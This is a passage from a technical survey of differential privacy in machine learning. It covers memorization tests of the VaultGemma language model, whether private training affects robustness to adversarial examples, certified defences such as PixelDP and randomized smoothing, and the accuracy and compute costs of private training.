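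Tampered starting weights could make actual leakage much worse than in an audit that started from an untampered model, though still within the proven limit. A developer who chooses ε = 8 because known attacks fail at that level is relying on those attacks extracting less than the proof allows. An attacker who controls the starting weights may be able to narrow that gap. With an untrusted model, it is safer to choose an ε at which the proven limit alone is acceptable.

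## Tests of VaultGemma, a released private language model

Most audits of private language models have covered fine-tuning on fairly small datasets. VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, let researchers test a model whose whole pretraining was private. Google prompted it with about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorization. In 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois found that it completed 7.6% of another set of passages word for word. Both results are compatible with the privacy guarantee, but how much VaultGemma memorized is harder to determine.

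### A guarantee for each sequence

According to *VaultGemma*, Google trained the one-billion-parameter model on the same data as the largest Gemma 2 model, after filtering out some personal information. The data is mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. The privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) compares training on all the data with training in which one 1,024-token sequence contributes nothing.

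Documents do not line up with sequences, so an article of 2,500 tokens would occupy parts of three or four sequences. Group privacy therefore gives the whole article an ε of 6 to 8. A phone number in the article would usually fall within one sequence and get the full guarantee. Repeated copies count as separate records, which weakens this protection. Suppose the phone number is ten random digits. If Google sampled the article once, the chance that VaultGemma gives the number in response to a particular prompt is less than one in a billion. If Google sampled it seven times, the maximum, the chance is at most about one in 7,000.

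In its announcement of *VaultGemma*, Google says that if only one sequence contains a fact, the model "essentially does not know that fact", while it can generally supply facts that many sequences contain. This is fair for a random phone number but less fair for something the model could already partly guess, because at ε = 2 a single sequence may still raise the chance of an answer from 10% to 74%.

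### A million ordinary passages

Google tested VaultGemma for memorization using the procedure in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It drew about a million samples, spread evenly across the sources of training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and compared the output with the next 50 tokens. VaultGemma produced no exact matches and no approximate ones (within a 10% edit distance), whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced training data at a detectable rate.

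Those rates had fallen over time as Google changed its architecture and training methods. VaultGemma used the older methods of Gemma 2, so the newer ones cannot explain its result. Its small size may have helped, since the smallest Gemma 3 model, which also has one billion parameters, memorized less than the larger ones.

On the model card, Google writes that the finding "strongly validates the effectiveness" of private pretraining at preventing memorization of individual examples. But the privacy proof already implied much of this. If a passage occurs in only one training sequence, and a model trained without that sequence could not complete it, then the chance that VaultGemma completes it is at most δ. A million such passages should yield at most about 0.0001 completions on average. Any match would therefore have pointed to repeated text, predictable text or a software error.

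A sample of a million could also miss rare failures. With no matches, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million (at 95% confidence), or about 38,000 of the roughly 12.7 billion sequences in the full dataset.

### Passages with many copies

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) used passages that a model was more likely to have memorized. It started with 15,000 passages from a public data-extraction contest, all taken from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. According to the paper, each 100-token passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. The paper also required that the continuation not appear in the prompt or merely repeat a few tokens. VaultGemma divides text into tokens differently from the model used in the contest, so the passages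 had to be converted, and 14,460 remained.

| Model | Exact | Within 10% | Exact, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages exactly, 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. With 75-token continuations, VaultGemma's rate fell to 4.3% and Gemma 2 2B's to 7.8%, widening the relative gap to 45%. Giving the attacker five tries helped about equally against both models.

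Diwan and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD reduces memorization but does not eliminate it. However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of DP-SGD, because Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma and Llama 3.2 1B was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also a weaker model overall, so it would probably complete fewer predictable passages even if none of the models had memorized anything.

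### How many copies the result implies

The two tests differ mainly in how often their passages occur. Google sampled its training data without looking for repeated text, while the Illinois researchers looked only for repeated text. The guarantee allows one copy of a passage to raise the chance that the model completes it by a factor of up to e², about 7.4. For five copies in five different sequences, the limit is e¹⁰, about 22,000. If models trained without those copies would complete such passages once in 290,000 attempts, the copies could raise the rate to 7.6% without violating the guarantee.

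Five copies can explain the result only if the passages were already somewhat predictable. For text that a model could not complete without seeing it, the privacy guarantee limits the chance of completion to about 4 in 10 million with five copies, and the limit exceeds 7.6% only with 12 or more. The same rough calculation as for the 410 poisoned sequences suggests that the actual number of copies was higher than 12. Over all of training, five sequences could have moved the model by only about 20 clipping lengths, compared with typical noise of about 190. Most of the completed passages were therefore probably either predictable or present in far more than five sequences.

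Diwan and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. In one, VaultGemma completed a cryptographic hash, a string of characters whose second half nobody can work out from the first. The hash belongs to code that websites copy to load a popular software library. Another example is the standard opening code of an iPhone app, which Apple's programming software generates for new projects.

Even the figure of five copies is uncertain. According to the contest's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Training Data Extraction Challenge*, the organizers chose passages that the language model GPT-Neo could reproduce exactly, but the instructions give no minimum number of copies. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* describes the contest as extracting "1-eidetic" text, which *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) defines as text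 that appears in at most one training example. For VaultGemma, the relevant number is the number of copies in Google's own data, which Google has not published.

Google's result is in some ways harder to explain. If passages like those in the Illinois test had made up just 1 in 10,000 of Google's samples, or 100 in total, VaultGemma should have completed about 13 of them at least approximately, and the chance of no matches would have been about one in a million. Software licenses and program templates could easily be that common in web pages and code. Google filtered its data to reduce the risk that the model would recite text, and this filtering may have removed many of them. The two results are consistent only if such passages were very rare in Google's sample, and confirming that would require the sample itself.

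### Whether VaultGemma had seen the passages

The training data is not public, so Diwan and colleagues could not check that it contained their passages. A model's ability to complete a passage does not prove that the passage was in its training data, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models on 33.6 billion tokens and collected the training passages that each model could complete exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

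The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers deleted all text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed about 1%. Some completed passages had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model with one billion parameters and found that licenses and other boilerplate were especially common among the passages it could complete.

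A completion based on near-copies of a passage still reveals training data, but the copies are harder to count. The privacy guarantee weakens with every sequence that contributes to the completion, even if none contains the exact passage.

Liu and colleagues mainly used continuations of 25 tokens, half as long as those in the VaultGemma tests, and length makes a large difference. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages and an estimated 1.8% of the unseen ones. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 others, which turned out not to be new text.

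Exact completion of 50 tokens is therefore strong evidence of memorization for encyclopedia prose, but weaker evidence for program templates, which vary much less. The hash needs no comparison, because a model can hardly produce the second half without having trained on it.

Cooper and colleagues recommend this kind of matched comparison for any claim of memorization, and outsiders could run one on VaultGemma. They would need templates, licenses and code that resemble the Illinois passages in type and length but were written after Google collected its data. If VaultGemma completed 7% of those too, most of the apparent memorization would be ordinary prediction. If it completed almost none, the Illinois result would still be evidence of memorization. The main difficulty is that new templates often reuse old ones, so they would have to exclude passages with earlier near-copies.

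Google could settle the question more directly by counting how often each of the 14,460 passages and its near-copies occur in the training data, then reporting the completion rate for each count. The completion rate for passages with no copies would show how much VaultGemma can predict without memorizing. To measure how much private training helped, Google would also need a non-private model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same batch size.

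### The search for personal details

Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is" and searched the web for the details in its answers. They matched the details to real people in two cases (1%). They caution that these matches are "not calibrated evidence of memorization", because nobody can confirm memorization without the training data.

The evidence is even weaker than the 1% figure makes it look. The prompts combined six templates with ten common first names, so there were at most 60 distinct prompts. The researchers always took the model's most likely next token, so repeating a prompt gave the same answer. A common full name paired with a large employer will also often match a real person by chance. In the published example, the model gave contact details for an employee of a London council. The researchers confirmed the name, the employer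 and that the email address existed, but only the country code of the phone number. Pairing randomly invented names with large employers and checking them in the same way would show how many matches to expect by chance.

### Later tests and the lack of a larger model

No later study appears to repeat either memorization test on VaultGemma. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested its knowledge of facts instead, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had several models write encyclopedia articles from the titles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported.

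On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43%, compared with 49% for Gemma 2 2B and 28% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model whose training data did not cover most of the subjects. On science topics, VaultGemma and GPT-2 XL both scored about 39%, and Gemma 2 2B scored 50%. VaultGemma had evidently learned some recent facts, but fewer than Gemma 2 2B, which was trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee allows it to learn facts that appear in many training sequences.

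Ramesh and colleagues also trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of them, even when each fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. VaultGemma reproduces some text at ε = 2, so the number of copies a private model needs to learn a text must depend on more than ε. VaultGemma's batches of about half a million sequences let it learn widely repeated text despite the noise.

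Completion tests do not measure ε, and the usual audits require planting records before training. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) developed a method for auditing models that are already trained. The auditor needs some records known to be in the training data and others known to be outside it. Someone might be able to tell these two groups apart without the model, for example because one group is newer. The method estimates how well they could do so and corrects the measured leakage for this difference. Cebere and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and on GPT-2 small, but not on VaultGemma.

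Outsiders also lack some of the information needed to check Google's calculation of ε. Dreben points out in *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, a May 2026 blog post, that Google did not publish the clipping limit or the exact sampling rate. Dreben proposes that before releasing a model, developers commit to the tests they will accept as evidence, so that neither side can later dismiss an unwelcome result by disputing the method.

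At its release, Google described VaultGemma as, to the best of its knowledge, the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no larger one, and Google's product page for VaultGemma describes only the one-billion-parameter version. Larger ordinary models tend to memorize more, but nobody can test whether the same holds under DP-SGD without a larger private model to compare with VaultGemma.

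## Theory and experiments on adversarial examples

Some researchers have suggested that privately trained models also resist adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that an attacker submits once a model is in use. Others have used the mathematics of differential privacy to build classifiers that provably resist them. Both approaches involve noise and a parameter called ε, but private training adds noise to gradients to protect training records, while the provable defense adds noise to the input at every prediction and does not protect training data.

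### Why private training gives no guarantee

A training method that ignores its data and always returns the same fragile image classifier satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest guarantee possible, because changing a training record never changes the result. An attacker can still fool the classifier by altering a few pixels of an input image, because the guarantee covers only changes to training records.

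Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether DP-SGD makes models more robust. Clipping could improve robustness by keeping unusual records from bending the decision boundary (where the predicted label changes) around themselves, but noise might reduce it by pushing the boundary closer to some inputs.

### Private models that were easier to fool

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a small network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD (noise multiplier 1.3, clipping limit 1, ε below 5). The ordinary model was 99.1% accurate and the private one 96.5%. They attacked both with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in small steps to increase the model's error. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 80.4% for the ordinary model and 60.9% for the private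 one. On average, test images were also about 16% closer to the private model's decision boundary than to the ordinary model's.

The private model was also less accurate on images with non-adversarial distortions. On a collection of digits distorted in about 30 ways, the ordinary model averaged 90.7% accuracy and the private one 74.7%. On digits with altered brightness, the ordinary model reached 96.7% and the private one 27.6%. The distortions were not designed using the models' gradients, so the gap cannot be an artifact of the attack method.

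In one contrary result, private models with much larger clipping limits kept more of their accuracy under strong attacks than ordinary models did. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that this robustness was probably an illusion. They trained two small networks on MNIST with several clipping limits and noise multipliers. In one network, projected gradient descent stopped making progress after about 10 steps when the noise and the clipping limit were both high. Many of that network's gradients were zero and others were extremely large, so they gave the attack little useful direction, a problem known as gradient masking.

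They then used the boundary attack, which needs only the model's predictions. It starts from an image the model misclassifies and moves it step by step toward the original while keeping it misclassified. The table gives the share of 1,000 correctly classified digits for which the attack found a misclassified image within a Euclidean distance of 1.

| Training | Custom network | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
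| Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.5% |
| Clipping limit 1, no noise | 19.5% | 38.0% |
| Clipping limit 10, no noise | 17.0% | 41.2% |
| Clipping limit 1, noise multiplier 1.3 | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| Clipping limit 10, noise multiplier 1.3 | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| Clipping limit 10, noise multiplier 3 | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The custom network with a clipping limit of 10 and a noise multiplier of 3 was among those that had seemed to withstand projected gradient descent. But private training did not always make networks easier to fool. When the attack could make changes of length 2, it fooled the ordinary custom network 83.2% of the time and the privately trained one with a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.3 70.9% of the time.

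(A related figure has caused confusion. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, cites a rise from 19% to 95% in these experiments as an increase in membership inference. The figures are success rates of the boundary attack.)

### How the clipping limit and learning rate matter

The two rows of the table with a noise multiplier σ of 1.3 have the same ε because ε is calculated from σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps, but not from the clipping limit C or the learning rate η. However, C and η also affect how far noise moves the model, because the random part of each step is proportional to ησC.

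Boenisch and colleagues raised C from 1 to 10 while keeping η at 0.05, which made the random part of every step ten times as large. A rough calculation from their settings suggests that noise alone would have moved each weight by about 0.03 over training at C = 1 and by about 0.3 at C = 10. If every gradient is longer than C, the useful part of each step also grows tenfold, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate tenfold. If the gradients are shorter than C, only the noise grows.

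In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) tuned both settings. They took an image network that others had trained on ImageNet without labels, kept it fixed, and trained only a final linear classifier on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy when projected gradient descent could change each pixel value by up to 2, 4 or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The last row uses adversarial training, in which the developer adds new, correctly labeled adversarial examples throughout training.

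| Training | No attack | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private (ε = 2), tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Private (ε = 2), tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary, tuned for accuracy | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 93.4% | 89.1% | 83.1% | 67.0% |

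At the same ε, accuracy under the middle attack could be 0.2% or 68.9%, depending on the training settings. The privacy budget had much less effect. With settings tuned for robustness, raising ε from 2 to 8 increased accuracy only from 68.9% to 71.1%. Even without privacy, raising the learning rate from 1/16 to 2 cut accuracy under the weakest attack from 79.6% to 41.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. An experiment that compares private and ordinary models at one arbitrary setting can therefore make either look more robust.

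Bu and Zhang conclude that private models can be more robust than ordinary ones, but the advantage is less certain than the middle column suggests. They tuned the models against the weakest attack, where the private model led by only about one point. The private model was also 4.6 points less accurate on unaltered images, and an ordinary model tuned to give up as much accuracy might have resisted the stronger attacks better. Bu and Zhang also call private models Pareto optimal, meaning that no more accurate model is also more robust. This holds only compared with ordinary training, because the adversarially trained model in the table is both more accurate and more robust than the private ones.

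The advantage mostly disappeared when Bu and Zhang trained whole networks. On photographs of faces labeled as smiling or not, the weakest attack cut an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy to 1.2% and private ones' to between 0.5% and 1.3%. Against an attack limited by Euclidean length, the ordinary model kept 66.9% accuracy and the private ones 47% to 57%. They had not tuned these models for robustness, so better settings might have helped.

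### Theories of clipping and noise

Bu and Zhang also explain how clipping could make a linear classifier more robust. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, one tightly grouped around −1 (standard deviation 0.2) and the other spread widely around 1 (standard deviation 0.8). The boundary that gives the fewest errors on unaltered inputs is at about −0.5, where the error rate is 1.8%. An attacker who can move every input by 0.3 can raise the error rate to 11.3%, mostly by pushing members of the tight class across the boundary. With the boundary at −0.29, the error rate would be 2.7% without the attack and 6.4% with it.

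Ordinary training moves the boundary toward −0.5 because badly misclassified members of the wide class produce large gradients. Tight clipping gives every record equal influence, so the boundary can settle closer to the wide class. Bu and Zhang prove that whenever a private classifier's boundary is closer to the wide class than the most accurate boundary is, there is an attack size at which no linear classifier is more robust. But the theory covers a classifier that learns only the position of its boundary, and the explanation of how training gets there sets the noise to zero, so it accounts only for the effect of clipping.

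The newer theory in Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, concentrates on noise. They study a small network with m neurons for each of two classes and bound its loss under attack by its loss on unaltered inputs plus an extra term. For an attack of Euclidean length ζ, the extra term is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{TC}{m}+\frac{\sqrt{Td}\,\sigma_n}{m}+\sqrt d\,\sigma_0\right)\zeta\sqrt d,$$

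where T is the number of training steps, d the dimension of each part of the input, σₙ the standard deviation of the noise in each update and σ₀ that of the starting weights. The middle part comes from privacy noise. Independent noise in T steps accumulates like a random walk, which adds a length of about √(Td)σₙ to a neuron's weights. Longer weights make the neuron react more strongly to a small change in its input. With a fixed privacy budget, σₙ itself must grow roughly in proportion to √T, so this part of the bound grows in proportion to T.

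This is an upper limit on the loss, so its growth with noise suggests, but does not prove, that private models are less robust. The experiments give some support. On artificial data, more noise raised the loss under attack for some groups of inputs. On MNIST at ε = 3, a small attack reduced accuracy only from 97% to 95%. When Xu and Chen shrank the digits inside a wide border, the attack reduced accuracy from 86% to 1%. They attribute this to noise drowning out weaker features, but without an ordinary model for comparison, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from private training.

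### PixelDP and its certificate

Differential privacy is most useful against adversarial examples when its definition is applied to the model's input. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis et al., 2018) treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbors if the change from one to the other is no larger than a chosen size L. The paper's method, PixelDP, adds random noise to the image or to an early layer of the network, so that neighboring images give similar distributions of outputs. Post-processing cannot weaken this guarantee, so the method works with almost any network.

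The classifier runs many times on the same image with fresh noise and averages the score of each class. Let A_k(x) be the random score of class k for image x, between 0 and 1. PixelDP certifies that k remains the top class under any change up to size L if

$$\mathbb E[A_k(x)]\;>\;e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb E[A_i(x)]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

The factor e^(2ε) appears because an attacker can lower the top score by up to a factor of e^ε and raise its rival by up to the same factor. Suppose "cat" has an average score of 0.7, "dog" has 0.3, and δ = 0. At ε = 0.4, an altered image must score at least 0.469 for "cat" and at most 0.448 for "dog", so the prediction is safe. At ε = 0.5, the limits are 0.425 and 0.495, so the certificate fails. The condition holds for any ε below ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. With scores of 0.99 and 0.01, it would hold for ε up to about 2.3.

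Repeated runs do not use up a privacy budget here, because nobody is trying to keep the image secret. The developer wants to estimate the average scores as precisely as possible, and more runs reduce the sampling error. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed about 300 runs for a certificate, which took 42 times as long as a normal prediction.

PixelDP was tested on Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, with a small noisy network placed in front of it. With noise set for changes of length 0.1, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and 59% of predictions were both correct and certified against changes up to length 0.09. Spread evenly over a 299 by 299 pixel image, a change of length 0.1 alters each color value by only about 0.05 on the 0-to-255 scale. In practice, the protected model resisted much larger attacks, remaining over 60% accurate against changes of length 0.5, while the ordinary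 model fell to 11%.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that normally distributed noise protects predictions much better than the PixelDP analysis could prove. If a classifier gives the top label on a share p_A of noisy copies of the input and the runner-up on a share p_B, no change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

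can alter the majority answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For shares of 0.7 and 0.3, this gives R = 0.52σ. The PixelDP rule for the same noise, with the best choice of ε and δ, certifies only about 0.13σ.

Cohen and colleagues get the larger radius by finding the classifier that is easiest to fool, given only its outputs on noisy copies of the original input. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to the attacker's change. For this classifier, a change of length r reduces the top label's share of the outputs from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), so no analysis that uses only these shares can certify a larger radius. They dropped the name PixelDP because their proof did not use differential privacy. However, the formula has the same form as the Gaussian ceiling on poisoning, with r/σ in place of kμ. It improves on PixelDP because, like that ceiling, it uses the full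 trade-off curve instead of a single pair (ε, δ).

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions for 49% of test images against changes of length 0.5, 37% at length 1 and 12% at length 3. A change of length 1 could move one color value from its minimum to its maximum, or alter 1,000 values by about 8 brightness steps each. Changing every color value in a 224-by-224-pixel image by 4 steps has a length of about 6, about twice the largest length above.

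### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls smoothing the state of the art in certification because it works with any architecture and on large networks. Its main drawback is that it usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces this number by calculating how noise spreads through a locally linear approximation of the network, which makes certification almost ten times as fast.

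That paper's comparisons also show how much later methods have improved on PixelDP. For attacks on CIFAR-10 whose pixel changes add up to at most 1, the original approach with Laplace noise certifies 33.2% of test images, while a 2020 method with uniform noise certifies 59.4%. Both figures are for classifiers trained on noisy images. Without such training, each method certifies only about 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes.

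Certificates that need no random sampling have also improved. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed *LipNeXt*, a network whose output can never change by more than the length of the change to its input. If the winning class is far enough ahead, a single calculation proves that no small change to the input can alter the prediction. This proof is certain, whereas smoothing's proof holds with high probability. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had at most 32 million parameters and performed poorly on ImageNet. The new design reached between one and two billion parameters and certified up to 8 percentage points more ImageNet images against changes of length 1 than they did.

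Researchers have begun to apply smoothing to language models, mostly to models used as classifiers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a language model used to detect attacks in network traffic. The model's measured robustness was up to 30 percentage points above its certified accuracy, partly because the measured figure excludes inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. Long generated answers are harder to certify because many answers may be acceptable, so there is no single label to keep fixed.

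### Protecting inputs and training data together

Certifying predictions against altered inputs does not protect the training data. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training algorithm does not make the training data differentially private, so someone might extract training images from a model even if all its predictions are certified. Values of ε in PixelDP and DP-SGD also cannot be compared, because ε refers to a change to an image in PixelDP and a change to the training dataset in DP-SGD. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combines private training with certificates for altered inputs, and the backdoor certificates described earlier cover changes to both the training data and the input.

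Defenses against adversarial examples can make training data less private. Cresswell describes a study in which all six defenses tested made membership inference more successful. Combining adversarial training with DP-SGD is possible but demanding, because the program must create altered copies of each record, compute gradients for them and account for their effect on the privacy budget. In Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiments, this combination at ε = 2 reached 75.6% accuracy against an attack that could change each value by 4 brightness steps. Private training alone reached 68.9%, and adversarial training without privacy reached 83.1%.

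## Measured costs of private training

Private training usually makes a model less accurate, because the noise that hides individual records also obscures patterns shared by many records. Developers can recover some of the accuracy with larger batches and more data, but these make training more expensive. The accuracy loss and added expense are high when a developer pretrains a language model privately, and often much lower when the developer only fine-tunes one privately.

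### Noise and batch size

DP-SGD adds noise once to the sum of a batch's clipped gradients and then divides by the batch size, so a larger batch dilutes the noise. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measure this with the noise-to-batch ratio,

$$\bar\sigma=\frac{\sigma}{B},$$

where σ is the noise multiplier and B the expected batch size. The ratio is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter of the average gradient, with the clipping limit as the unit of length. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 and batch of 517,989 sequences give a ratio of about 1.2 in a million. Spread over a billion parameters, that noise has a total length of about 0.04 clipping lengths. The average gradient can be at most one clipping length and is usually much shorter. If the batch had held only 1,024 sequences, the same noise multiplier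 would have produced noise 19 clipping lengths long.

Doubling the batch halves the ratio if the noise multiplier stays the same. But it also doubles the chance that a given record takes part in a step, so the developer needs a higher noise multiplier to keep the same guarantee. For VaultGemma, the increase would have been about 7% by a rough calculation, so doubling the batch would still have cut the ratio almost in half. The benefit shrinks as batches take up more of the dataset. The table shows this for 10 million records, 16,000 steps and a fixed Gaussian guarantee of μ = 0.5 (ε ≈ 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵).

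| Batch size | Noise multiplier needed | Noise-to-batch ratio | Change from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.79 | 40 in a million | |
| 40,000 | 1.21 | 30 in a million | −24% |
| 80,000 | 2.14 | 27 in a million | −12% |
| 160,000 | 4.11 | 26 in a million | −4% |

Beyond that point, the developer can lower the ratio only by collecting more data, taking fewer steps or accepting a larger ε.

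Private training also has to compute and clip a separate gradient for every record, whereas ordinary training needs only the total. Each gradient for a billion-parameter model contains a billion numbers, so memory limits how many a chip can handle at once. According to *VaultGemma*, each chip processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before every update. With 2,048 chips, this allowed batches of up to 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the average batch. McKenna and colleagues estimate that clipping and noise add little arithmetic if the software is efficient, so most of the extra computing goes into the large batches.

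### Smaller models trained on more text

McKenna and colleagues looked for the best use of a fixed computing budget. They trained versions of BERT, a model that predicts missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They then predicted the loss for many combinations of ε, dataset size, model size, batch size and number of steps.

The best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was typically between 1,000 and 100,000, while a common rule for ordinary training is 20. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio for ordinary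 training.

More computing also stops helping at some point, unless the developer adds data or accepts a larger ε. The table gives the predicted best settings near that point, with δ = 10⁻⁸. Lower loss is better.

| Records | ε | Operations | Parameters | Steps | Batch size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 2.81 |
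| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 58,000 | 220,000 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 94,000 | 880,000 | 1.36 |

More training data can offset the higher loss that comes with a stronger privacy guarantee. The predicted loss is the same for 100 million records at ε = 4 as for 10 million at ε = 64.

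These are predictions, because McKenna and colleagues ran their main experiments with a batch of 1,024 and calculated how larger batches would change the noise. In a separate test of this shortcut, batch size affected the loss in ways the noise-to-batch ratio did not capture. Still, Google used a refined version of the method to plan VaultGemma, and the model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

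### VaultGemma's computing and its scores

Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its own AI chips, and shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make the large batches practical. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, or 53,000 per parameter. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters.

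The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, ARC-Easy tests school science, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
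| ARC-Easy | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| TriviaQA | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is largely fair, but VaultGemma scored below GPT-2 on three of the six tests that Google reported for both, including HellaSwag. VaultGemma also trailed the non-private Gemma 3, partly because it used Gemma 2's older architecture and training methods. The largest gap was in general knowledge, where VaultGemma answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3 did.

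### Private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned the language, so it has much less left to learn from noisy updates. In Waheed and colleagues' backdoor experiment on movie reviews, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by at most two points. Accuracy fell further for other models and tasks. Noor and colleagues measured accuracy at several privacy budgets, with training settings chosen for each model. The first three columns of results are for sorting news articles into four topics, and the last three are for identifying the logical relation between two sentences.

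| Model | News, no privacy | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | Logic, no privacy | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.6% | 87.1% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 91.6% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 80.6% | 72.0% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.1% | 75.3% | 77.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 90.7% | 82.5% | 83.9% | 59.9% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the choice between ε = 3 and ε = 8. Training settings also mattered. On the logic task at ε = 5, Gemma-3-1B reached 72.4% accuracy with settings chosen for it, but 58.0% in the extraction experiment, where private and ordinary training shared the same settings. The loss came from the noise, because clipping alone in the extraction experiment lowered accuracy on the logic task by 0.2 points for one model and raised it by 2 to 10 points for the other three.

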